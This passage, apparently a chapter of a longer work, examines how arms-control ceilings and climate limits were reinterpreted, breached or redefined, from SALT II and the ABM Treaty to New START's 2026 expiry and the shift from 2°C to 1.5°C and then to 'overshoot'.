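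The B-52 whose deployment broke the SALT pact landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on 28 November 1986, with no cruise missiles aboard. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reports that every other NATO member had urged Reagan to reconsider, and that Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands publicly deplored the decision that day. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator who usually supported the Pentagon, said it would help the Soviets more than the Americans because Soviet factories could expand missile production sooner. John Chafee, a Republican senator, said it "just handed (Moscow) an excuse" for an arms race. An aide to another senator pointed out that the Soviets had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to stay within the treaty, while the United States had dismantled 48.

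Congress could have tried to force Reagan to comply by attaching conditions to the defence budget, but its leaders had dropped such an attempt in October to avoid embarrassing him before his summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland.

The arms race that Chafee feared did not happen. Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and in 1991 the two countries signed START, which capped warheads as well as launchers. The breach probably did little to bring about the treaty, since Gorbachev had his own reasons to want cuts. But the episode suggests that exceeding a ceiling by one bomber matters less when both governments are already negotiating a lower one.

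### "Currently consisting of"

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles, partly because each side would otherwise build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The treaty allowed each country two sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Article V of the treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying systems that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based".

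This was a problem for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", such as lasers. Harbour notes in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* that the public record does not make clear whether McFarlane had cleared this with the president. A columnist quoted in Irish's *SDI and the ABM Treaty* thought this reading of the treaty should embarrass "the most brazen lawyer in town".

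The lawyers were arguing over two passages. Article II defines an ABM system as one meant to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, covers future systems "based on other physical principles" and makes specific limits on them subject to discussion.

Under the broad interpretation, the list in Article II is complete, so "ABM system" means the technology of 1972, and Article V's ban on testing in space covers nothing else. On this reading, space lasers fall under Statement D, which calls for talks before deployment but does not forbid testing. Supporters of this reading asked why the negotiators would have written Statement D if Article V already covered lasers.

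On the narrow interpretation, "currently" introduces examples. Anything built to stop strategic missiles is an ABM system, whatever technology it uses, so Article V bans testing a laser in space. Statement D still has a purpose, because Article V does not cover fixed land-based systems. A country could develop and test a fixed land-based laser, but would need the other country's agreement to deploy it.

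The narrow reading fits the words better, since the broad one requires "currently" to mean "only". But supporters of the broad reading also argued from the negotiations. According to a government paper published by the Office of the Historian, the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviets resisted and accepted only the limit on deployment in Statement D. If so, the United States was holding itself to a ban on testing that the Soviets had never accepted.

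Nunn, who became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 1987, went through the classified negotiating record and concluded that the Soviets had accepted the ban. In speeches that spring, he set out his findings and pointed out that Richard Nixon's officials had presented the narrow reading to the Senate in 1972 and that both countries had since acted on it. He also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that the Senate had consented to the treaty as Nixon's officials explained it, and that its consent would mean little if a later president could substitute another explanation.

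Reagan was candid about the motive. He said that as SDI progressed, the narrow interpretation "could interfere with and set us back", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. His administration kept the broad reading as its official legal position but told the Pentagon to stay within the narrow one for the time being. For example, Nitze reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that a planned space experiment called Delta 181 followed the narrow rules.

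Congress then used the budget to make that restraint compulsory. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin attached a provision to the 1987 defence bill that barred spending on tests outside the narrow reading. Republicans held up the bill for months. The compromise paid only for tests that the Pentagon had already described to Congress, all of which fitted the narrow reading. Later budgets repeated the restriction, and Bill Clinton's administration formally dropped the broad interpretation in 1993.

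Even if the broad reading of the ABM Treaty had prevailed, SDI's supporters would have gained only part of what they wanted. A Senate minority staff study summarised in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* defends that reading at length, but the accompanying text concedes that it would allow development and testing, not deployment, and that only deployment would protect anyone.

Gorbachev meanwhile tried to tighten the same treaty. At the Iceland summit of October 1986, he asked that SDI research be confined to the laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, Shultz replied that this would change the treaty rather than interpret it. He was right, though critics were saying the same of McFarlane's reading.

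The American law on aid to Pakistan had also depended on a disputed word, "possess". The president issued the certificates under that law himself, and the convenient reading lasted for years. In the ABM case, senators could read the negotiating record themselves, and they controlled the funding.

### A radar in Siberia and a lawful exit

The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, violated the ABM Treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could also help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found it under construction, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

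The Soviets held to this for six years. Then, in October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government dismantled it. It did so without a court order, because Washington had refused to sign a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and Gorbachev wanted that treaty more than an unfinished radar. It also helped that the radar was the size of a stadium and the Soviets could not hide it.

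The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in June 2002 through its exit clause, which let a country leave on six months' notice if it stated what "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of attack by terrorists and hostile states. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force.

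The United States judged for itself whether events were extraordinary enough to justify leaving. Even so, leaving was more honest than the broad interpretation. Reagan's lawyers had wanted the freedom to test in space while keeping the rest of the treaty, including the cap on Soviet interceptors, whereas Bush had to give up the whole treaty and say so in public. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for ending conditions in earlier treaties, including this one, and found that they mostly provide for a state that wants to leave early and do not say when the whole agreement should end because its purpose has been met.

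The naval treaties between the world wars had a gentler option than abandoning them, known as the escalator clause. In 1922 the main naval powers limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France agreed in London to reduce the guns to 14 inches, provided that all the 1922 signatories accepted the change by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16 inches. The treaty also let its members build larger ships if an outsider did, and in 1938, when Japan would not disclose what it was building, they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. This early relaxation condition let the three countries respond to Japan while keeping the treaty, but it did not restrain Japan, which was already building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

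### New START runs out

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*. A third ceiling limited each country to 800 launchers, deployed or not. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once, for up to five more. The two governments extended it in 2021.

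Verification ended before the ceilings did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying that Moscow "couldn't allow" American inspections (Republic World, 2026), but Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The following month Russia stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023), and the United States withheld its own data in return.

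The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the previous year and might have gone slightly over. Inspectors on the ground could have checked, but without them the limit had become hard to verify, even though its wording had not changed.

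On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the ceilings for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. By January he was saying "If it expires, it expires" (DW, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry complained on 4 February that Washington was "deliberately" ignoring its ideas (The Kyiv Independent, 2026). It added that neither side would have any obligations under the treaty once it expired (BusinessDay). The treaty expired the next day, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one.

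An Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2026) said that this left the two arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. That is not quite right as a matter of law, because SALT II never came into force, the United States stopped observing it in 1986, and START took effect only in December 1994. But for most of the time between 1986 and 1994, the two governments were either negotiating START or waiting to ratify it, whereas in February 2026 they were not negotiating a replacement.

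The United States and Russia may have come close to a deal to keep the limits temporarily. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) cites a report that American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi discussed observing them informally for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but Washington did not. When the American official Christopher Yeaw was asked on 17 February about a deal, he replied "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A week after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov had told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

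So Russia kept the numbers as a self-imposed, conditional limit, roughly as Reagan treated SALT II before 1986. This version is weaker in one respect, because the United States has made no matching promise. The day after the expiry, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, pointed out that the United States has spare nuclear capacity it could deploy "if directed by the president".

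Some of that capacity is on the US Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines, which were built with 24 missile tubes each. The navy disabled four tubes per boat to comply with New START, and reopening them would add 56 launchers. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still counted 20 working tubes per boat in October. The twelve smaller submarines that will replace the fleet will have 16 tubes each and carry 192 missiles in total, compared with 280 now. Howard wants the navy to build more.

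Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, sees Russia as the greater danger. She told the Senate in February that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster while Washington was trying to respond to China's growing arsenal. Nunn had made a similar argument about Soviet missile factories in 1986.

Neither government appears to have announced passing the old ceilings. Without inspections or exchanged data, this is weaker evidence of restraint than it would once have been, especially for warheads. American policy may also be moving away from a strategic build-up. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review would put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, a mission that has driven demand for more strategic weapons. But the review would put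 more weight on tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for regional wars and were never limited by New START.

Diplomacy has moved slowly. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* [How the American "better" became the enemy of the good], 2026). The following month the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization were still expressing regret that the offer to keep the limits had come to nothing (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

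On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. China has long refused to join such talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement did not repeat this condition. That could be a small opening, but Trump had told an interviewer that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons first.

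## How the global warming limit moved from 2°C to 1.5°C

Governments made the limit on global warming stricter, whereas Washington and Moscow let their ceilings on strategic weapons expire. In 2010, governments agreed to keep the average global temperature less than 2°C above its pre-industrial level. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to stay "well below" 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Both times, their pledges to cut emissions implied about 3°C of warming. Tightening the limit was easier because it didn't oblige any government to cut emissions by a specific amount.

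### A rough guess and a round number

The 2°C limit goes back to the economist William Nordhaus, who needed a limit on carbon dioxide for a computer model of the energy system. He knew of no earlier attempt to suggest one. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), he reasoned that the climate should stay within its normal long-term range, and that warming of more than 2 or 3°C above the average temperature of the time would take it outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years.

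Nordhaus's model limited carbon dioxide rather than temperature, allowing at most a doubling. Estimates at the time put the warming from a doubling at between 0.6 and 2.4°C. Nordhaus called this way of setting limits "deeply unsatisfactory" and the limits themselves "rough guesses", and he was not certain whether carbon dioxide should rise or fall. In the model, the cheapest way to stay within the limit was to leave emissions uncontrolled until the 25-year period centred on 2020.

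By 1990, according to The Conversation, scientists were saying that the risk of extensive and unpredictable damage would rise rapidly at 2°C above the pre-industrial average. This threshold was stricter than Nordhaus's 2°C, because the world had already warmed a little by 1975. In 1992 the UN climate convention committed its members to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not define the word.

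In the mid-1990s an advisory council to the German government proposed limiting both the amount and the speed of warming. On a graph, the permitted area had a curved edge. Discussions with other scientists and interested groups gradually reduced this to a straight line at 2°C. Schelling's theory of conspicuous limits would predict something like this, since governments can agree on a round number much more easily than on a curve.

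The European Union's environment ministers adopted a 2°C warming limit in June 1996, together with a carbon dioxide limit of 550 parts per million (DeSmog, 2022). The pre-industrial level was about 280 parts per million, so 550 was almost the doubling that Nordhaus had modelled. By 1996 scientists expected a doubling to cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming in the long run, so warming would probably pass 2°C even if carbon dioxide levelled off just under 550.

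In 2009, a group of leaders negotiated the Copenhagen Accord at the end of a failing summit. The accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The members of the climate convention formally adopted the limit a year later in Cancun.

The phrase "the scientific view" overstated the role of science in setting the 2°C limit. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016), in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, point out that no scientific assessment had defended or recommended a particular target. Research could show that the risks grow with temperature and that 2°C would be outside anything human societies had lived through, but it could not determine how much risk is acceptable or whether islanders should bear more of it than people inland. Knutti and colleagues compare the choice to agreeing on a single speed limit for all roads. In Altman's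 terms, 2°C is an arbitrary line, because scientists have found no global threshold there that separates safe from dangerous.

### The islands' campaign and the review clause

The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of countries threatened by rising seas, wanted a limit of 1.5°C and used the slogan "1.5 to Stay Alive". The group won over the least developed countries and much of Africa, and by 2009 more than 100 countries supported the lower limit. Common Dreams (2015) quotes Archbishop Desmond Tutu's warning that a goal of about 2°C would "condemn Africa to incineration".

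Small island states did not secure a 1.5°C limit at Copenhagen, but the accord called for an assessment by 2015 that would consider strengthening the goal, including in relation to 1.5°C. The Cancun decision turned this into a formal review, to run from 2013 to 2015.

This resembles a relaxation condition in reverse, because governments agreed in advance on when they would consider making the limit stricter. They named no finding that would trigger a change, so they were not bound to any result. But the agreement gave the islands a date, a question that had to be answered and a right to call in scientists. Lowford's council provided none of these for its four-metre mark, and never said who could move it or on what evidence.

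### "Guardrail" and "defence line"

The review centered on a series of meetings in which government delegates put about 260 questions to more than 70 experts, many of them from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) sets out the results.

The report's central finding was that governments should stop treating 2°C as a "guardrail" below which everything is safe. At 2°C, coral reefs, Arctic sea ice and many poor people with little means to adapt would be at high risk. The report recommended treating 2°C as a "defence line" to hold firmly, while aiming for less warming. One IPCC lead author who attended the session in Lima went further, calling 2°C "utterly inadequate" for the people most at risk, according to *Two degrees climate change target 'utterly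 inadequate', commentary says* (2015).

The evidence for 1.5°C was thinner because few studies had looked at it. The IPCC's experts improvised by grading each major risk in steps, such as from "very low" to "low", and estimated that going from 1.5 to 2°C would raise a risk by half a step on average. They also warned that the lower limit would cost more and depend more on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The report concluded that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", and that governments might still wish, as a precaution, to stay as far below 2°C as possible.

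At talks in Bonn in June 2015, Saudi Arabia and China questioned the push for a substantive decision on the report, according to Third World Network, which follows the negotiations for developing countries. Chiew's *2013-2015 review* describes several delegations warning against picking and choosing from the findings. Delegates put the matter off until the Paris summit that December.

### The Paris bargain

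Many negotiators arrived in Paris expecting to settle on 2°C. An adviser to the government of St Lucia recalls in Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015) that negotiators from the bigger countries were surprised, and in some cases shocked, to find 1.5°C under negotiation. Island states and the least developed countries had been putting it into the drafts since 2011. By halfway through the summit, some 114 governments backed it. Saudi Arabia objected, and Barbados's environment minister replied, in effect, that leaving out 1.5°C would deny Barbadians' right to exist.

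The French hosts needed the vulnerable countries' consent, so they found wording that included both numbers. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets the goal of holding warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands got their number into a treaty, oil exporters kept out the word "decarbonisation", and every government kept the right to set its own emissions pledge. That right probably explains why large emitters could accept a limit they had resisted for years.

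"Well below 2°C" is a ceiling on warming, while "pursuing efforts" is a duty to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Both are goals for the agreement as a whole. Article 4 adds a collective aim of balancing greenhouse gas emissions with removals in the second half of the century. It also requires each country to submit a pledge every five years, take measures at home aimed at meeting it, and make each new pledge go further than the last, but a country that misses its pledge faces no penalty.

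The Paris Agreement also does not say how far below 2°C "well below" is. Official documents have mostly expressed it as a probability of staying under 2°C, such as 66 per cent. Lamboll and Rogelj (2026), in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C*, calculated the peak warming that each probability implies. Their figures are medians, so actual peak warming is as likely to be above each figure as below it.

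| Chance of staying below 2°C | Median peak, using the science of 2013–14 | Median peak, using the science of 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.83°C | 1.85°C |
| 83% | 1.63°C | 1.67°C |
| 90% | 1.54°C | 1.57°C |

The figures in the right-hand column are higher because scientists had become more certain about how the climate responds. A government that is very unsure needs a wide margin to have a 90 per cent chance of staying below 2°C. As the uncertainty shrinks, so does the margin, until warming of 1.95°C could satisfy the test, even though that is not "well below" 2°C in the ordinary sense. Better science alone could therefore erode the limit, without bad faith or any change to its wording. Lamboll and Rogelj propose fixing the median instead, and find that existing interpretations of "well below" converge on a peak of between 1.65 and 1.8°C.

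### The 2018 report

Governments adopted the 1.5°C figure at the Paris conference and only then commissioned the main assessment of it, a special report from the IPCC. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes 1.5°C as a target that came out of the negotiations and that the IPCC then endorsed.

The report *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published in October 2018, projected that 70 to 90 per cent of warm-water coral reefs would be lost at 1.5°C, and more than 99 per cent at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would be free of sea ice in about one summer per century at 1.5°C, compared with at least one per decade at 2°C. Seas would rise about ten centimetres less by 2100 at 1.5°C than at 2°C, exposing up to ten million fewer people to the resulting risks.

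The political origin of the question doesn't make these findings less sound, but it did affect which temperatures were compared. Governments learned a great deal about 1.5°C and 2°C and much less about 1.7°C, which is closer to what "well below 2°C" seems to mean. The findings also make it hard to call 1.5°C safe. Experts in the 2013–2015 review thought up to half of coral reefs might survive at that level, but the 2018 report projected that at most 30 per cent would.

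The report also set out a timetable for cutting emissions. To keep to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. For 2°C, it would have until about 2070 to reach net zero. Campaigners, companies and many governments adopted the 2050 date. At the Glasgow summit in 2021, governments resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and they kept that goal a year later in Egypt. By then, people judged climate policy against 1.5°C, which had been the secondary goal in the Paris Agreement.

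### A duty for everyone and for no one

Some researchers had already argued against using any temperature target. In October 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the retired astrophysicist Charles Kennel proposed in *Nature* that governments drop the 2°C goal and track a set of planetary "vital signs" instead. According to Dickinson College's *Ditch the 2°C limit?*, they thought the goal was out of reach without "heroic assumptions" about technology and cooperation. They also objected that no government could tell from the goal what it had to do. Kennel said in *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'*, a 2014 University of California release, that when diplomats negotiate a temperature, "they do not know what they are signing up to".

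Oliver Geden, a German political scientist, made the second objection most forcefully. A temperature target applies to the whole Earth, and there is no scientific formula for dividing the work among countries. Any government can therefore declare its policies consistent with the target, and Geden (2016) argues that no country can be held responsible if the world misses it. *The Paris Agreement and the inherent inconsistency of climate policymaking* adds that most discussion of climate policy wrongly assumes that what governments say, decide and do will match.

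Upton and Lowford could run into the same problem if they agreed to keep their lake above four metres without saying how much each may pump. If the level fell, each could blame the other. They could even raise the limit to four and a half metres, and neither would have to give anything up until somebody tried to divide the pumping.

Defenders of the target replied within days. Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of "Ditch the 2°C warming goal!"* disputes the claims that 2°C was out of reach and could not be translated into emission limits for countries. Dickinson College calls reopening such a hard-won agreement "an invitation to inaction". In *Backtracking from 2C goal abandons island states to the waves*, Ronny Jumeau, a Seychelles diplomat who spoke for the small islands, told Climate Home News that 2°C was already at the high end of what they would accept.

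The two sides were partly talking about different steps. The defenders are right about the first, which is turning a temperature limit into a global total for carbon dioxide emissions. Scientists can do this because warming rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. Geden is right about the second step, dividing that total among countries, which requires a judgement about fairness that governments have never agreed on.

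Knutti and colleagues took a position in between. They considered temperature the best quantity to target, because people have measured it for over a century and it tracks both emissions and damage. But they found that the 2°C target had failed to produce the necessary emissions cuts. They also thought the argument over 1.5 or 2°C was irrelevant for now, since both limits required much the same decisions immediately.

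Geden wanted governments to replace the temperature limit with a goal of zero emissions, which any country, city or company can apply to itself. That goal is a better guide to action, and many governments have since set net-zero dates, but they based those dates largely on the temperature limit. The adviser to St Lucia doubted that countries in Paris could have agreed on any timetable for zero emissions without a temperature limit, because opponents would have said there was no basis for choosing a date.

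In July 2025 the International Court of Justice narrowed the gap that Geden had identified. It advised that 1.5°C is the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal, and that countries must submit pledges that together can achieve it. The opinion is not binding, and the court did not say how large any country's share should be.

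## How exceeding 1.5°C came to be called temporary overshoot

Three months after the International Court of Justice gave its opinion, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the world was going to exceed 1.5°C. Governments have kept the number, but they increasingly describe it as a level warming should return to, rather than one it should not pass, as they did previously.

In everyday English, overshooting a limit means exceeding it. *Overshoot* (Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the IPCC uses the word more narrowly, for warming that passes a level and then returns to or below it within a set period, such as this century. If the world warms by 1.8°C and then cools to just under 1.7°C, it has overshot 1.7°C but permanently exceeded 1.5°C. Anyone who calls the coming breach of 1.5°C an overshoot in this sense therefore assumes that somebody will later reverse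 it.

### Pathways that end at 1.5°C

That assumption comes from integrated assessment models, computer models of the world's energy, farming and economy. Researchers set a climate limit, and the model calculates the cheapest way to meet it. Emissions have to fall extremely fast if the limit applies in every year. If it applies only in 2100, it is cheaper to emit more now, let the temperature exceed the limit, and take carbon dioxide out of the air later. In most of these models, the removal comes from new forests and from power stations that burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide.

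Removing carbon dioxide later looks cheap partly because the models discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a removal cost of $200 a tonne in 50 years counts as about $17 today, so the cheapest pathway postpones any cut that costs more than $17 a tonne now. Nordhaus's model had postponed cuts in the same way. According to Reisinger and colleagues, some early studies of overshoot were meant to show this saving.

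Warming peaks roughly when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, and temperatures fall only once people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. Deep cuts in methane, which breaks down in the air within decades, can help lower temperatures a little.

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C drew on 90 pathways that ended the century at or below that level. Only nine of them stayed below it throughout. Another 44 went over by less than 0.1°C, and the other 37 by more. The IPCC's 2022 report turned these differences into two classes:

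- "No or limited overshoot" means exceeding 1.5°C by up to about 0.1°C, for up to several decades.
- "High overshoot" means exceeding it by 0.1 to 0.3°C, also for up to several decades.

Both classes require a better than even chance of being back under 1.5°C in 2100. A pathway that peaked at 1.8°C could therefore still count as returning warming to 1.5°C.

The IPCC labelled overshoot openly, and there is nothing wrong with modelling it. But allowing overshoot changes what the limit forbids. Upton and Lowford could agree to keep their lake above four metres, let it drop to 3.7, and say they were keeping the agreement because they would refill the lake in 70 years through a pipeline that nobody had built.

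### What 2024 showed

The year 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. The World Meteorological Organization put the warming at about 1.55°C, and many news outlets ran headlines saying that the world had broken the Paris limit.

A single year above 1.5°C did not breach the limit, because the limit applies to the long-term average, which the IPCC measures over 20 years. Reisinger and colleagues note that natural variation can put a single year about 0.25°C above or below that average. An El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had added to the heat of 2023 and 2024. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) estimated that 2024 was 1.52°C above the pre-industrial level and that human activity accounted for 1.36°C of this.

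Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025) found that, for lower levels of warming, the first year above a level usually fell within the 20-year period whose average reached it. As the first year above 1.5°C, 2024 was therefore good evidence that the world was close to crossing that threshold, though it did not show that the world had already crossed it.

A long average is a sensible measure because without one, a strong El Niño could breach the limit and a volcanic eruption could restore it the next year. But a long average takes years to show a breach. By November 2026 long-term warming stood at about 1.4°C, and Forster and colleagues put the rate of human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, warming would reach 1.5°C in about 2030. But a 20-year average centred on 2030 includes the temperatures of the late 2030s, so nobody could calculate it from measurements alone until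 about 2040, ten years after the world had passed the limit.

Richard Betts, a British climate scientist, and colleagues proposed in 2023 to shorten the wait by combining the past ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten. Governments have not agreed on a method, and the Paris Agreement doesn't say who should declare a breach. In Altman's terms the line is hard to verify, even though temperature measurements are public. This has mattered little so far, because UN bodies have announced the breach in advance. It may matter more in the 2030s, when a government that wants to dispute a breach will be able to wait for the full average.

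### Dividing the carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues estimated that the budget for a 50 per cent chance was 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2025. People emit about 42 billion tonnes a year by burning fossil fuels, making cement and clearing land. At that rate the budget lasts

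130 ÷ 42 ≈ 3.1 years,

which takes it to early 2028. The Global Carbon Project, another scientific group, put the budget at 170 billion tonnes at the start of 2026. That is enough for about four years, to the end of 2029. At the beginning of 2027, then, about one year's emissions are left on the lower estimate and three on the higher. The gap between the two sounds large, but it is worth only about 0.04°C of warming.

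The Paris Agreement has no provision that takes effect when the carbon budget runs out. The temperature keeps rising by around 0.1°C for every five years of emissions at today's level, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

If five years of emissions add 0.1°C, cooling the planet by 0.1°C would require removing about five years' worth of emissions, or 210 billion tonnes. Returning to 1.5°C from a peak of 1.7°C would require removing about 420 billion tonnes, or less if methane cuts contributed to the cooling. Over 50 years, that is more than 8 billion tonnes a year, in addition to the removal needed to cancel any continuing emissions.

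Forests and other managed land now take up about 2 billion tonnes a year, which the 42 billion figure already allows for. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, removed about 1.3 million tonnes a year, according to the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. They would have to grow more than 6,000-fold to do the job alone. New industries can grow very quickly, as solar power has, but people buy solar panels for the electricity, and almost nobody has a use for buried carbon dioxide. Governments would therefore have to pay for most of the removal or force companies to pay.

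### From "within reach" to "inevitable"

For years, official texts avoided the subject of exceeding 1.5°C. In 2023 the Dubai climate summit promised to "keep 1.5°C within reach", although that already looked unlikely. Reisinger and colleagues describe how the phrase came to mean that warming could pass 1.5°C as long as the excess was small and brief and the temperature came back down before 2100. They add that this vagueness suited governments, which could call their policies consistent with 1.5°C while the world went past it. Oliver Geden, one of Reisinger's co-authors, had made much the same complaint about temperature targets a decade earlier.

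The court's opinion made the limit firmer at an awkward moment. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, had led the campaign for the opinion. The Paris Agreement makes 1.5°C a secondary goal, but governments had resolved at one summit after another to pursue it, and the court treated those decisions as an agreement about how to read the treaty. The governments' later statements therefore tightened the treaty, whereas Reagan's lawyers had reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to loosen it. The court also said that a state which fails to protect the climate, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production, may be committing a wrongful act under international law. The duty is mostly to make an effort, so exceeding 1.5°C would not by itself prove that any state had broken the law.

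In October 2025 Guterres told the World Meteorological Organization that "overshooting is now inevitable". The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported soon afterwards that long-term average warming would very likely exceed 1.5°C within ten years. That November, governments at COP30, the UN climate summit in Belém, Brazil, adopted a final decision that did not mention fossil fuels. IntelliNews' *COP30 didn’t go far enough to address the Climes Crisis* reports that the decision was the first from such a summit to acknowledge a likely overshoot, and that it called for limiting the overshoot's extent and duration.

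UNEP went further on 21 October 2026, announcing in its annual emissions gap report that the chance of closing the gap with "no or limited" overshoot "has been lost". The gap is the difference between the emissions countries have pledged and those a temperature limit allows. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the main passages. UNEP now measures the gap against a "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, in which warming has a 66 per cent chance of peaking no higher than 1.7 to 1.8°C and about a 50 per cent chance of being back at 1.5°C or less by 2100.

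The new comparison made the gap smaller. Under countries' pledges for 2035, emissions would be 25 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases too high measured against the old scenario, which assumed that cuts had started in 2020, but 16 billion tonnes too high against the new one. The difference of 9 billion tonnes comes from the choice of scenario rather than from any cut in emissions. This is redefinition, much as when the reservoir managers kept moving their sign. But UNEP published both figures and explained the change, and a pathway that required cuts in 2020 was no longer a useful guide to policy.

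UNEP defends the new scenario as consistent with staying "well below 2°C", so that phrase now limits how far warming may overshoot 1.5°C, and 1.5°C has become the level to return to by 2100.

UN bodies described the state of the 1.5°C goal differently. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP called a temporary breach "inevitable" but still held that countries could keep the Paris goals within reach. On the same day, the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC) published *Climate* (2026) under a headline that called the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable".

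Three weeks later, on 12 November, Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates countries' climate policies, warned that the temperature might not come back down. Its *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to "irrecoverable overshoot"* (2026) called on governments to start cutting emissions rapidly and stop supporting the fossil fuel industry to avoid that outcome. The IPCC defines an overshoot as temporary, so "irrecoverable overshoot" is a contradiction by its definition, but the phrase describes the danger well. Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026) gives the group's estimate of warming under existing policies as up to 2.7°C. Returning from there to 1.5°C would mean removing about 60 years' worth of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate.

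### A continuing duty or an excuse

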